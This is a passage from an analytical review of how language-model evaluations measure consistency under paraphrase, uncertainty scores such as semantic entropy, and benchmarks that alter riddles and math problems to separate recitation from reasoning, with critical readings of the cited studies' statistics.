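A failure on a reversed comparison can be hard to interpret. In one case, Sonnet accepted that the square root of any real number is at least zero, but rejected the equivalent statement that zero is at most the square root of any real number. The model was inconsistent, but the correct answer depends on a convention. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as zero, so both statements are true. Under the usual school convention, negative numbers have no real square root, and a careful student might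 reject both statements.

### Adding false statements

All the original theorems are true, so a program that always replied TRUE would have perfect accuracy and perfect consistency. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false counterpart of each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one. Including paraphrases, the new set had 316 true and 350 false statements. They tested Sonnet and Haiku on this set and averaged each model's accuracy on the true statements with its accuracy on the false ones. Sonnet scored 93.2 per cent and Haiku 89.3 per cent, while always replying TRUE would score 50 per cent.

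| Model | True theorems, right every time | False counterparts, right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 82% |

Rewording made the models reject true statements more often than it made them accept false ones. Thomas and Thomas conclude that rewording makes the models fail to recognize theorems they know. But the models would show the same pattern if they tended to answer FALSE whenever the phrasing was unusual, which would be more a habit of response than a gap in understanding.

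The balanced test also leaves out the models that looked most consistent, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, which tied for first place on the true theorems. In an earlier pilot, eight models judged 25 false statements made from five simple falsehoods. DeepSeek V3 wrongly accepted 32 per cent of them and GPT-4o 16 per cent, the two highest rates. Five falsehoods are too few to prove that either model is biased towards answering TRUE, but such a bias could explain part of their apparent consistency.

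### Harder theorems and a test of facts

On the original theorems, more accurate models also had a smaller "invariance gap". For each theorem, this gap is

IG = √[p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of wordings that the model gets right. It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the model is right half the time. The correlation between accuracy and the average gap was −0.965, but Thomas and Thomas point out that the formula makes a strong correlation almost inevitable.

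On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ran from 38 to 81 per cent, the correlation was only −0.415 and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Thomas and Thomas take this as evidence that the link between accuracy and stability depends on difficulty. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. If a model were equally accurate on every theorem, raising its accuracy from 86 to 96 per cent would cut the gap from 0.35 to 0.20, while raising it from 40 to 60 per cent would leave the gap at 0.49. On the harder theorems, the models fall in the range where accuracy has much less effect on the gap. With only nine models, the correlation is also too uncertain to show that the link disappears.

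The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had the smallest gaps on the harder theorems (17.3 and 17.6 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for the next model). They had no such advantage on the easier theorems, where R1 changed its answer on 18.4 per cent of those it knew. Working through a problem at length may help most on harder problems.

Thomas and Thomas then checked whether the invariance gap is related to reasoning in particular. They gave the nine models 60 questions on formal logic and, for comparison, 60 on general facts. If the gap measured reasoning, it should have correlated more strongly with the logic scores than with the fact scores. The correlations were 0.625 for logic and 0.622 for facts. After controlling for accuracy on the theorems, the logic correlation fell to 0.335, which was not significant.

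Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of check for psychological tests, and answer consistency failed it. The sample is small, and recalling facts may draw on some of the same abilities as logic. Still, the result gives no reason to think that stable answers show anything about reasoning beyond a model's general ability.

### When the paraphrase is wrong

All these measures assume that the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. If it doesn't, a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. The problem is worst for scores that require a model to answer every version of a question correctly, because one faulty paraphrase can make it fail the whole set.

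Thomas and Thomas used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases and instructed it to preserve the exact logical content. One kind of rewording replaced the logical connective, for example with "exactly when". Human annotators examined 15 of these and found that seven, or 47 per cent, were wrong. For example, one theorem states that if a number divides each of two others, it divides their sum. The paraphrase says that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part. This is false because 3 divides 4 + 2 but divides neither 4 nor 2. Models that correctly replied FALSE were marked wrong. Removing the faulty items reduced the failure rate for this kind of rewording from about 22 to 11 per cent.

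To find such errors with little effort, Thomas and Thomas flag any paraphrase that most models get wrong after getting the original right. They applied this to 129 problems from MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes machine-made paraphrases, and flagged four. Without those four, GPT-4o dropped from second to fourth among four models. This drop reflects a small difference in scores, since the percentages imply that only one problem had separated each model from the next.

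The method cannot distinguish a faulty paraphrase from a valid one that most models get wrong. For example, one flagged MathCheck item had changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes" a day, and all four models answered 2,100 where the answer key had 35. Since 2,100 minutes is 35 hours, the question may have specified the unit poorly, or the models may have failed to convert. Removing every such item would make models look more stable than they are. The method can also miss faulty paraphrases. A manual check of MathCheck found four others that it had not flagged, because the models had still given the expected answers.

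The paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers* went through stricter checks. Human annotators agreed with between 92 and 98 per cent of the automatic decisions, depending on the question set, and with 92.4 per cent for GSM8K. If the other 7.6 per cent of GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and spread at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase among their eight or so. All 13 models lost between 3 and 7 points of average accuracy on the reworded GSM8K problems, and faulty paraphrases could explain why even strong models did.

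The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional judge of meaning, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7 per cent. They report that their conclusions did not change, which is true of the weaker models. For Qwen 3-0.6B, the most common result differed from the original one on 17.7 per cent of problems before the extra check and 18.8 per cent after it. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the rate fell by about half, from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent. The test itself may therefore account for a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in better models.

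### Consistent and wrong

A model's answers can also be stable because they barely depend on the question. On SimpleQA, Qwen 2.5-7B answered 0.4 per cent of the original questions correctly, yet gave conflicting results on only 5 per cent of the sets. It declined to answer 97 per cent of the questions. Declining may be sensible for a model that doesn't know the facts, but its consistency score alone could not distinguish it from a model that knew nearly all of them.

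Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found this pattern on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On average, models chose different options for different wordings of the same question in 15 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

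The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models, where the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weakest models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but say that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are wrong so often.

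Six of the smaller models probably chose the same option number every time. In the researchers' accuracy table, these models, which come from several developers, have almost the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks. They average 24 per cent, where random guessing would give 25. The researchers kept the options in the same order in every paraphrase, so a model that always chose option 1 would be perfectly consistent.

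Excluding such models is reasonable when the aim is to compare capable ones, and the correlation of 0.79 suggests that consistency is more informative among those. But this correlation, like the one for style, combines models and benchmarks, so differences in difficulty between the benchmarks may account for part of it.

Capable models can repeat mistakes too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it later judges what it wrote. In one of the 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it writes a correct answer with flawed reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is flawed. Scores run from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Like studies that paraphrase questions,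 these tests bear on whether a model that agrees with itself can be trusted, but they measure a different kind of consistency from giving the same answer to a paraphrase.

They compared these scores with a set of 215 mistakes that models had made in medical conversations and physicians had confirmed, such as failing to tell a heart patient with chest tightness to seek urgent help. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated Y, the share of the relevant mistakes that the model reproduced. They then fitted the equation

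log[Y / (1 − Y)] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

where A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and C is its consistency.

Across 440 pairs of model and concept, greater consistency was associated with more mistakes, even after controlling for exam accuracy. The estimated coefficient on consistency, β₂, was 1.116 (p = 0.036). An increase in consistency of one standard deviation (0.21) corresponds to about 26 per cent higher odds of reproducing a mistake. For a model that reproduced half of the mistakes, the share would rise to about 56 per cent.

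The evidence for this "dilemma" is fragile. The relation holds only when comparing models with each other, and there were at most ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently did not have significantly more mistakes (the coefficient fell to 0.147, with p = 0.66). The result also depends heavily on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. Without that test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236).

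The study is observational, so some other difference between the models, such as a tendency to agree, may explain both their consistency and their mistakes. In several of the tests, "yes" is the consistent reply, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a habit of saying yes. A model that tends to agree with what it reads might score well on these tests and also accept a patient's own explanation of a dangerous symptom.

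## Similar wording as a sign that an individual answer is right

Models differ in size, training data and house style, and any of these can affect how consistently they write. Comparing one model's responses to different questions removes those differences. This comparison can show whether the model is more likely to be right about a question when it words its responses to that question similarly. For someone using a model, this matters more than how the model ranks against others.

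Researchers who study this usually sample several responses to the same prompt, so the responses differ by chance, whereas CRS also changes the instruction. The researchers then compute an uncertainty score, which is higher when the responses differ more, and evaluate it by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

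The simplest of these scores is lexical similarity, the average ROUGE-L or BLEU over all pairs of responses. BLEU is based on the short runs of words two texts share. ROUGE-L makes up half of RCScore's Lexicality, so among studies of individual answers, those that use lexical similarity come closest to testing RCScore.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Lexical similarity treats any change of wording as uncertainty, even if the meaning stays the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring variation in meaning instead. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The usual measure of how spread out these probabilities are is entropy:

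H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of the wording here is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", even though the model would then name the same city nine times in ten. Adding together the probabilities of answers with the same meaning gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call entropy calculated this way semantic entropy.

The researchers grouped the answers using a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, and the smaller model's judgements matched their labels more than 92 per cent of the time on both.

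They then drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, it did significantly better than lexical similarity measured by ROUGE-L. The ten answers to a trivia question fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

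The randomness of the sampling also mattered. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. At lower temperatures the answers varied too little to be informative, and at higher ones they became less accurate. A sampled form of beam search, which concentrates on likely texts, produced less varied answers than ordinary sampling and a lower AUROC (0.735 against 0.758). A setting that makes responses more alike can therefore make their similarity a weaker sign that an answer is right.

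### Wording and meaning compared

A larger comparison shows how much the value of either approach depends on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. They used three small models from 2023 (Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2) because one of the tasks relies on human labels for those models' responses. For scores that compare responses, they sampled ten responses per question at temperature 1.

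In the first task, models give short factual answers from memory. In the second, they write long factual passages, and a passage counts as an error if it contains too few supported claims. The third is RAGTruth, in which models summarise a supplied text, answer questions about it or turn data into prose. People have marked any statement in the responses that the source does not support. In the fourth, the questions are about things that do not exist, and the right response is to say so. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

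| Basis of the score | Short answers | Long passages | Supplied text | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording, ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Shared wording, BLEU | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shared meaning, averaged over pairs | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Model's probability for its own response | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
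| Length of the response | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The fairest comparison of wording with meaning is between the ROUGE-L and "shared meaning" rows. Both measures average similarity over pairs of responses, but ROUGE-L counts shared words, while the shared-meaning measure estimates whether each response implies the other. The shared-meaning measure does better on all four tasks, though by only 0.02 on long passages.

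The egg problem illustrated why similar meaning is a better sign of a right answer than similar wording. Rephrasing a right answer greatly lowers lexical similarity, while changing only its number hardly lowers it.

Semantic entropy scored 0.68 on short answers, barely ahead of ROUGE-L at 0.67. Counting the groups scored 0.73, so the simpler method did best here, although it had not in the earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues. Grouping by meaning is sound, but its benefit depends on how a researcher turns the groups into a score.

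Similar wording was somewhat informative about whether a short answer was right. But the reference answers in that task average about six tokens, and in a text that short, using the same words is nearly the same as giving the same answer. On long passages, which are closer in form to the worked solutions that RCScore compares, the two wording scores reached only 0.55 and 0.57, while the best scores based on meaning reached 0.65. This evidence is indirect because the passages are factual rather than mathematical, but it gives little reason to expect shared wording to be a strong sign that a long response is right.

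On the other two tasks, the wording scores fell well below 0.5, so similarly worded responses were more often wrong. For questions about nonexistent things, this is probably because a model's responses are more alike when it invents every answer than when it sometimes responds that it doesn't know. The models accepted the false premise in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. For the supplied texts, the mixture of tasks may have lowered the score. If turning data into prose led to both uniform wording and more unsupported statements, that alone could push the score below chance.

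A user could reverse a score below 0.5, but only after finding out whether higher values go with right or wrong answers on that task. Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of the 46 scores on one task was a poor predictor of their ranking on another. With the model held fixed, the average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) was between 0.09 and 0.13.

Response length also complicates the results, because ROUGE-L depends on it. With the larger Llama model on the supplied texts, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of responses contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. For that model, token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores. A researcher who reports that similar responses are more often right should check whether length explains the result.

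An AUROC also does not give the chance that a particular answer is right. The three models got between 86 and 93 per cent of the short questions wrong. Suppose that 13 per cent of answers are right, and that a user trusts an answer when its wording is similar enough across samples. At an AUROC of 0.67, a cut-off that accepts 60 per cent of the right answers would accept roughly 35 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right would then be

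(0.13 × 0.60) / (0.13 × 0.60 + 0.87 × 0.35) = 0.20

Consistent wording would have raised the chance of a right answer from 13 to 20 per cent, leaving four accepted answers in five wrong.

### Confident mistakes

Every score based on agreement is less reliable when a model has learned something false, such as a popular misconception. The model will repeat the error in every sample, so neither the wording nor the meaning of its answers will indicate that they might be wrong.

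*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen 2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the three other models in the comparison. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models.

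This gap may be misleadingly large. TruthfulQA provides both right and wrong answers to each question, and Cho and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on those answers. Semantic entropy describes how a model responds to a question, so it is the same for every answer to that question. If they also scored semantic entropy on the provided answers, it could hardly have done much better than chance.

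Their explanation is still plausible, and another of their results supports it. They also used P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Unlike semantic entropy, P(True) can differ between two answers to the same question. For Qwen 2-7B it reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA in the same analysis. The model seems to have learned the misconceptions as true, and a score based on the model's own judgment cannot show that they are false.

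### Acceptable variety

The opposite problem arises when a question has several good answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example "What is a date?" A model might reply that it is a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. These replies differ in meaning, so semantic entropy is high, but all are acceptable. Another model could give replies that vary just as much but include some nonsense, and semantic entropy would not distinguish the two. A third could repeat the same nonsense nearly every time and appear confident.

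Their alternative uses a judge, such as another language model, to decide whether each sampled response is acceptable, and measures confidence as the share of responses judged acceptable. With OPT models of four sizes, this generally predicted correct responses better than semantic entropy did. On 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, it did so even when people grouped the answers by meaning for semantic entropy while a model judged acceptability for the alternative. It also did better on unambiguous questions, which Ilia and Aziz attribute to it catching confident errors.

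Agreement is attractive as a proxy because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The improvement loses this advantage, because the judge has to recognise a good answer. If the judge is prone to the same errors as the model, it will approve them.

Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, but they too can be solved in more than one valid way, as the two routes to 45 in the pencil problem showed.

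### Why different routes are stronger evidence

Agreement between a model's solutions is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the solutions were reached independently. Similarly, two witnesses who tell the same story are much more convincing if they have never spoken to each other than if one is repeating the other. In a technique called self-consistency, a user samples several worked solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer, however the solutions are worded. This works when wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, so that the correct answer gets more votes than any single mistake.

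Suppose that each solution has a probability p of being right, that errors spread evenly over k wrong answers, and that two solutions are independent. They can match by both being right, with probability p², or by both reaching the same wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)²/k. If they match, the chance that they are right is

P = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²/k]

With p at 0.7 and ten possible wrong answers, the chance that a matching answer is right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.009), or about 98 per cent. If the second solution copies the first, the two are certain to match, so the chance stays at 70 per cent. The table shows some cases in between, and one in which agreement is harmful.

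| How the two solutions are related | One solution right | Right if they match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, ten equally likely wrong answers | 70% | 98% |
| Independent, only one possible wrong answer | 70% | 84% |
| Second copies the first half the time, ten wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Second always copies the first | 70% | 70% |
| Independent, but with one common misconception | 30% | 16% |

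Copying half the time removes most of the benefit, because most matches then come from copying. The last row is structured like a TruthfulQA question. The two solutions are independent, but each is more likely to reach the misconception than the truth, so a match makes the right answer less likely. When errors are spread evenly over k wrong answers, a match helps only if the right answer is more likely than each wrong one, or p > (1 − p)/k. With ten wrong answers, even a model that is right 20 per cent of the time meets this condition, and a match raises its chance of being right to 38 per cent.

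Similar wording suggests that solutions are not independent. Two solutions that match almost word for word probably reflect the same choices, including any mistake. If a model solves the pencil problem twice by the same multiplication and subtraction, the second solution adds little evidence, whereas a second solution that counts in boxes checks the result by different arithmetic. If a user already knows that the final answers agree, varied solutions should therefore inspire more confidence than uniform ones, other things being equal, but CRS ranks the uniform ones higher.

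The argument for variety is compatible with the finding that similar wording goes with correct short answers. In a six-token answer, similar wording mostly shows that the answers match, and matching answers are good evidence that the answer is right. That argument concerns what similar wording adds once the answers are known to match. In a long solution, most of the similarity is unrelated to the final answer.

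Other things are often not equal, though. A familiar problem may produce both uniform wording and a right answer, so in a mixed set of problems the uniform solutions could still be right more often. To test the argument, a researcher would have to compare pairs of solutions with the same final answer, on problems of similar difficulty, and see how often the answer is right when the wording is similar and when it is different. The comparisons by Kuhn and colleagues and by Agnimo and colleagues do not separate the cases this way. For now, the preference for variety depends on the arithmetic and on the assumption that varied wording reflects different ways of reaching the answer.

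A model may describe the same calculation in two styles, and the second description adds no evidence that the answer is right. When Sun and colleagues compared solutions across languages, the similarity of whole responses was a poor guide to whether the steps matched. Agreement between answers is stronger evidence when the methods differ, and different wording is only a rough sign that they do. Even different methods are not fully independent when they come from the same model, because it may misread the question the same way in every attempt.

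### Changing the context, phrasing or language

Researchers can make a model's attempts less alike by changing the prompt between them. Ilia and Aziz point to methods that reword the question or the instruction, change the worked examples in the prompt, or collect responses from several models. A match despite such changes is better evidence that an answer is right than a match between repeats of the same prompt, to the extent that the changes lead to different ways of reaching the answer.

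Under greedy decoding, a change of instruction as small as those in Jang and colleagues' study may lead to nearly the same solution, in which case four matching answers are little better evidence than one. Translating the problem seems to change the solution more. Sun and colleagues found that a model's steps matched less well between languages than between English paraphrases, so getting the same answer in two languages is probably stronger evidence that the answer is right.

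Changes of this kind mainly expose errors that depend on the prompt. If a phrase in the original question caused the error, a paraphrase may avoid it, and the answers will then differ. These changes are much less useful for exposing false claims the model has learned, which it may repeat however the question is phrased and in every language it learned them in.

### Depth and originality of explanations

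*Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) presents TraCE-LLM, a method that judges each explanation directly by scoring its depth of reasoning and its originality, both from 0 to 10. An explanation that repeats the prompt or follows a template gets a low originality score, so the score reflects style as well as ideas.

Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each answered 135 multiple-choice questions five times under each of three prompt styles, for 10,125 responses in all. The same five models then scored the responses, and each response received the median of their scores.

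Correctness had an average correlation of about 0.33 with depth and 0.08 with originality, so freshly worded explanations were hardly more likely than formulaic ones to accompany a right answer. Median originality scores were slightly lower for right answers than for wrong ones, averaging 6.3 against 6.7. This fits the idea that familiar questions get standard explanations, but it doesn't test the independence argument, which is about differences between several solutions with the same answer.

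Brom and colleagues also report that 17.8 per cent of correct answers were poorly justified, with a depth score below 4. They call this compressed reasoning and suggest that the models, especially the smaller ones, had used shortcuts. Their table does not support the figure. The lowest median depth score it gives for any correct answer is 5.0, so none would fall below 4. The individual scores in the table average about 8 or more and vary too little for 17.8 per cent to fall below 4. A short explanation would also be weak evidence of a shortcut, because one of the three prompts asked only for a brief explanation.

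A more basic weakness of the depth scores is that they carried almost no information about which explanations people considered deep. Three people rated 135 of the responses using the same scale. They agreed with one another moderately well about depth (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57), and the AI judges agreed with one another better still (0.69), but the correlation between the two groups' median scores was −0.02. If the AI judges learned similar ideas of good reasoning from similar training data, their agreement is little evidence that their scores are right.

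## Experiments that change what the problem asks

A model that can solve a problem should respond to changes in the problem's meaning but not in its wording. Paraphrase studies test only the effect of wording, and a model can pass them by recognising a familiar problem and reproducing its usual solution. To test whether a model responds to meaning, researchers change the correct answer while keeping most of the words, much as Thomas and Thomas did with their false theorems.

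### A riddle with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second "Sunday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain. The table adds a paraphrase and shows invented responses from two models.

| Prompt | Model that reasons | Model that recites |
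|---|---|---|
| Original: in on Sunday, one night, out on Sunday | "Sunday is the name of the horse." | "Sunday is the name of the horse." |
| Paraphrase: arrives on Sunday, sleeps there once, leaves on Sunday | "Sunday is the name of the horse." | "Sunday is the name of the horse." |
| Altered: in on Sunday, one night, out on Monday | "He arrived on Sunday and left the next day, which is Monday." | "Sunday is the name of the horse." |

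Both models have perfect style and answer consistency on the first two prompts. Only the altered riddle separates them, and the model that recites gets it wrong by staying consistent. In practice, the model that reasons might even score lower on the first two prompts, because working out an explanation each time gives it more chances to vary its wording.

### Changing the numbers

The mildest change is to give a problem new numbers. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned GSM8K's primary-school problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that changing values or inserting a clause lowered accuracy by more than 60 per cent in some cases. The two edits test different things, because new numbers usually change the answer and an inserted clause may not, but the survey gives one figure for both.

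Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, applied the idea to harder problems from three American school competitions: the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One problem asks for the area of the region where

||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1

The researchers replaced each 1 with a variable a, which makes the area 8a². A model that has memorised the original answer, 8, will be wrong when a is 3, because the area is then 72.

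They made up to five versions of each problem and scored models in two ways. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions. The strict score, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. The table shows some of the results for the 2025 AIME.

| Model | Original problems (%) | Loose score (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |
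| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| Light-R1-7B | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

The paper's headline figures come from the strict score, which for six 7-billion-parameter models was on average 48, 59 and 73 per cent lower than the original score on the three competitions. The loose score was only about 15, 16 and 14 per cent lower. Most of the drop in the strict score therefore comes from requiring every version to be right, which magnifies ordinary errors, as it does with paraphrases. A fairer baseline for the strict score would be how often a model solves the unchanged problem five times in a row, but Yao and colleagues do not report this.

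The loose score is the better evidence of memorisation. Qwen 2.5-Math-7B solved 36.9 per cent of the original AMC problems but only 22.7 per cent of the versions with new numbers, a large drop given that the method stayed the same. The drop was much smaller for the strongest models. O4-mini lost about six percentage points on the 2025 AIME, or two of the exam's 30 problems.

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model has memorised the answer, but a model that has memorised the method will still pass by reciting the steps with the new values. Researchers also train models on equivalent variants like these, but the test is the same however a model was trained.

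### Making the usual method fail

A stronger test changes a condition so that the familiar method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a large set of competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students edit each one in two ways. A simple edit changed the answer but not the method. A hard edit, also kept as small as possible, changed both.

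For example, in one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. There are 720 ways to pick three people in order, of which 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the condition meant that all three sat consecutively, and answered 1/12.

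| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but memorisation cannot explain the whole drop, because the hard versions also require more difficult mathematics. To separate the two causes, the researchers read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, concentrating on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude's to memorisation. Because the sample was only 20 solutions, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be between about 20 and 60 per cent.

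Some of these errors were subtle. One original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini worked on the new equation but still listed several integers, as the original problem had asked.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 hard versions it had previously got wrong, but failed 24 it had got right. Claude gained 57 and lost 27. Some answers would have changed on a simple rerun, so these counts overstate both the help and the harm from the example.

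*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much easier problems, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. Its test, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of short Chinese word problems and puzzles, mostly at primary-school level. In one pair, two cars set off from cities 300 kilometres apart at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. In one version they drive towards each other and meet after about 2 hours 18 minutes, and in the other they drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers excluded edits that only changed numbers, because models handle those well.

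Yan and colleagues tested 23 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points on the altered problems, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 86 to 23 per cent and OpenAI's o1 from 86 to 30 per cent. Extended reasoning helped with the original problems but hardly at all with the altered ones. They had chosen the original problems because leading models could solve them, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat on any replacements, but 52 points is far more than this is likely to explain.

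### Riddles and trap questions in 2026

Newer models still make these mistakes, though some make far fewer than others. Fascendini and colleagues gave 30 riddles and their altered versions, ten times each, to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested 100 people, each on three riddles and three altered versions.

| | Riddles right (%) | Altered versions right (%) | Looked for a trick in riddles (%) | Looked for a trick in altered versions (%) |
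|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 82.7 | 49.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 11.6 |

People tended to err by taking riddles literally, while models tended to err by looking for a trick. Reading literally helps on the altered versions, where the trick was removed, so this habit partly explains people's higher score there. But people also adapted more. When the trick was removed, the share of responses that looked for one fell by 52 points for people and 33 points for models. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted correctly, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered versions.

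A further experiment supports the idea that the models were reciting. The researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. If the altered versions were simply difficult, memorising the originals should not have made models worse at them.

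The models answered without extended reasoning and explained themselves in only one sentence, so these results describe quick answers. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested some of the same models with extended reasoning on 100 questions designed to invite a wrong answer. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail there. The user has to sail, because the boat must be at the dock. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3 to 80.3 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 70.7 to 74.0 per cent, but it made both models worse at some kinds of question.

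Those small gains suggest that longer reasoning does not remove the problem. However, Tang did not include unaltered versions of the questions, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from recitation. Tang also did not test people for comparison. The paper reports ten runs per question but only 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which is inconsistent.

Superficial cues can also affect how reasoning models approach a problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied smaller models trained on the written reasoning of stronger ones. Some of that reasoning goes directly to an answer, and some includes checking and revision. Which approach the smaller models used depended more on irrelevant words in the question than on the structure of the problem. They reasoned too little about sums with an unusual condition, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), and too much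 about simple questions of fact.

All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models also suggests that the weakness is not inevitable in language models.

### One-word changes mislead people too

The riddles make people look more flexible than models, but everyday questions can mislead both. Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and 46 models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that changing the soup's location from the stove to the table misled people and models alike. People averaged 71 per cent correct across all the questions.

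Models resembled people in other ways too. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali. People were right 64 per cent of the time about distant places like Chicago and 58 per cent about nearby objects like the painting, and models generally did better on distant places too. Across 22 combinations of question type and format, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4-12B correlated with that of people at 0.89. Stronger models were more accurate than people (90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87 per cent for GPT-5.2), and their errors were less like people's.

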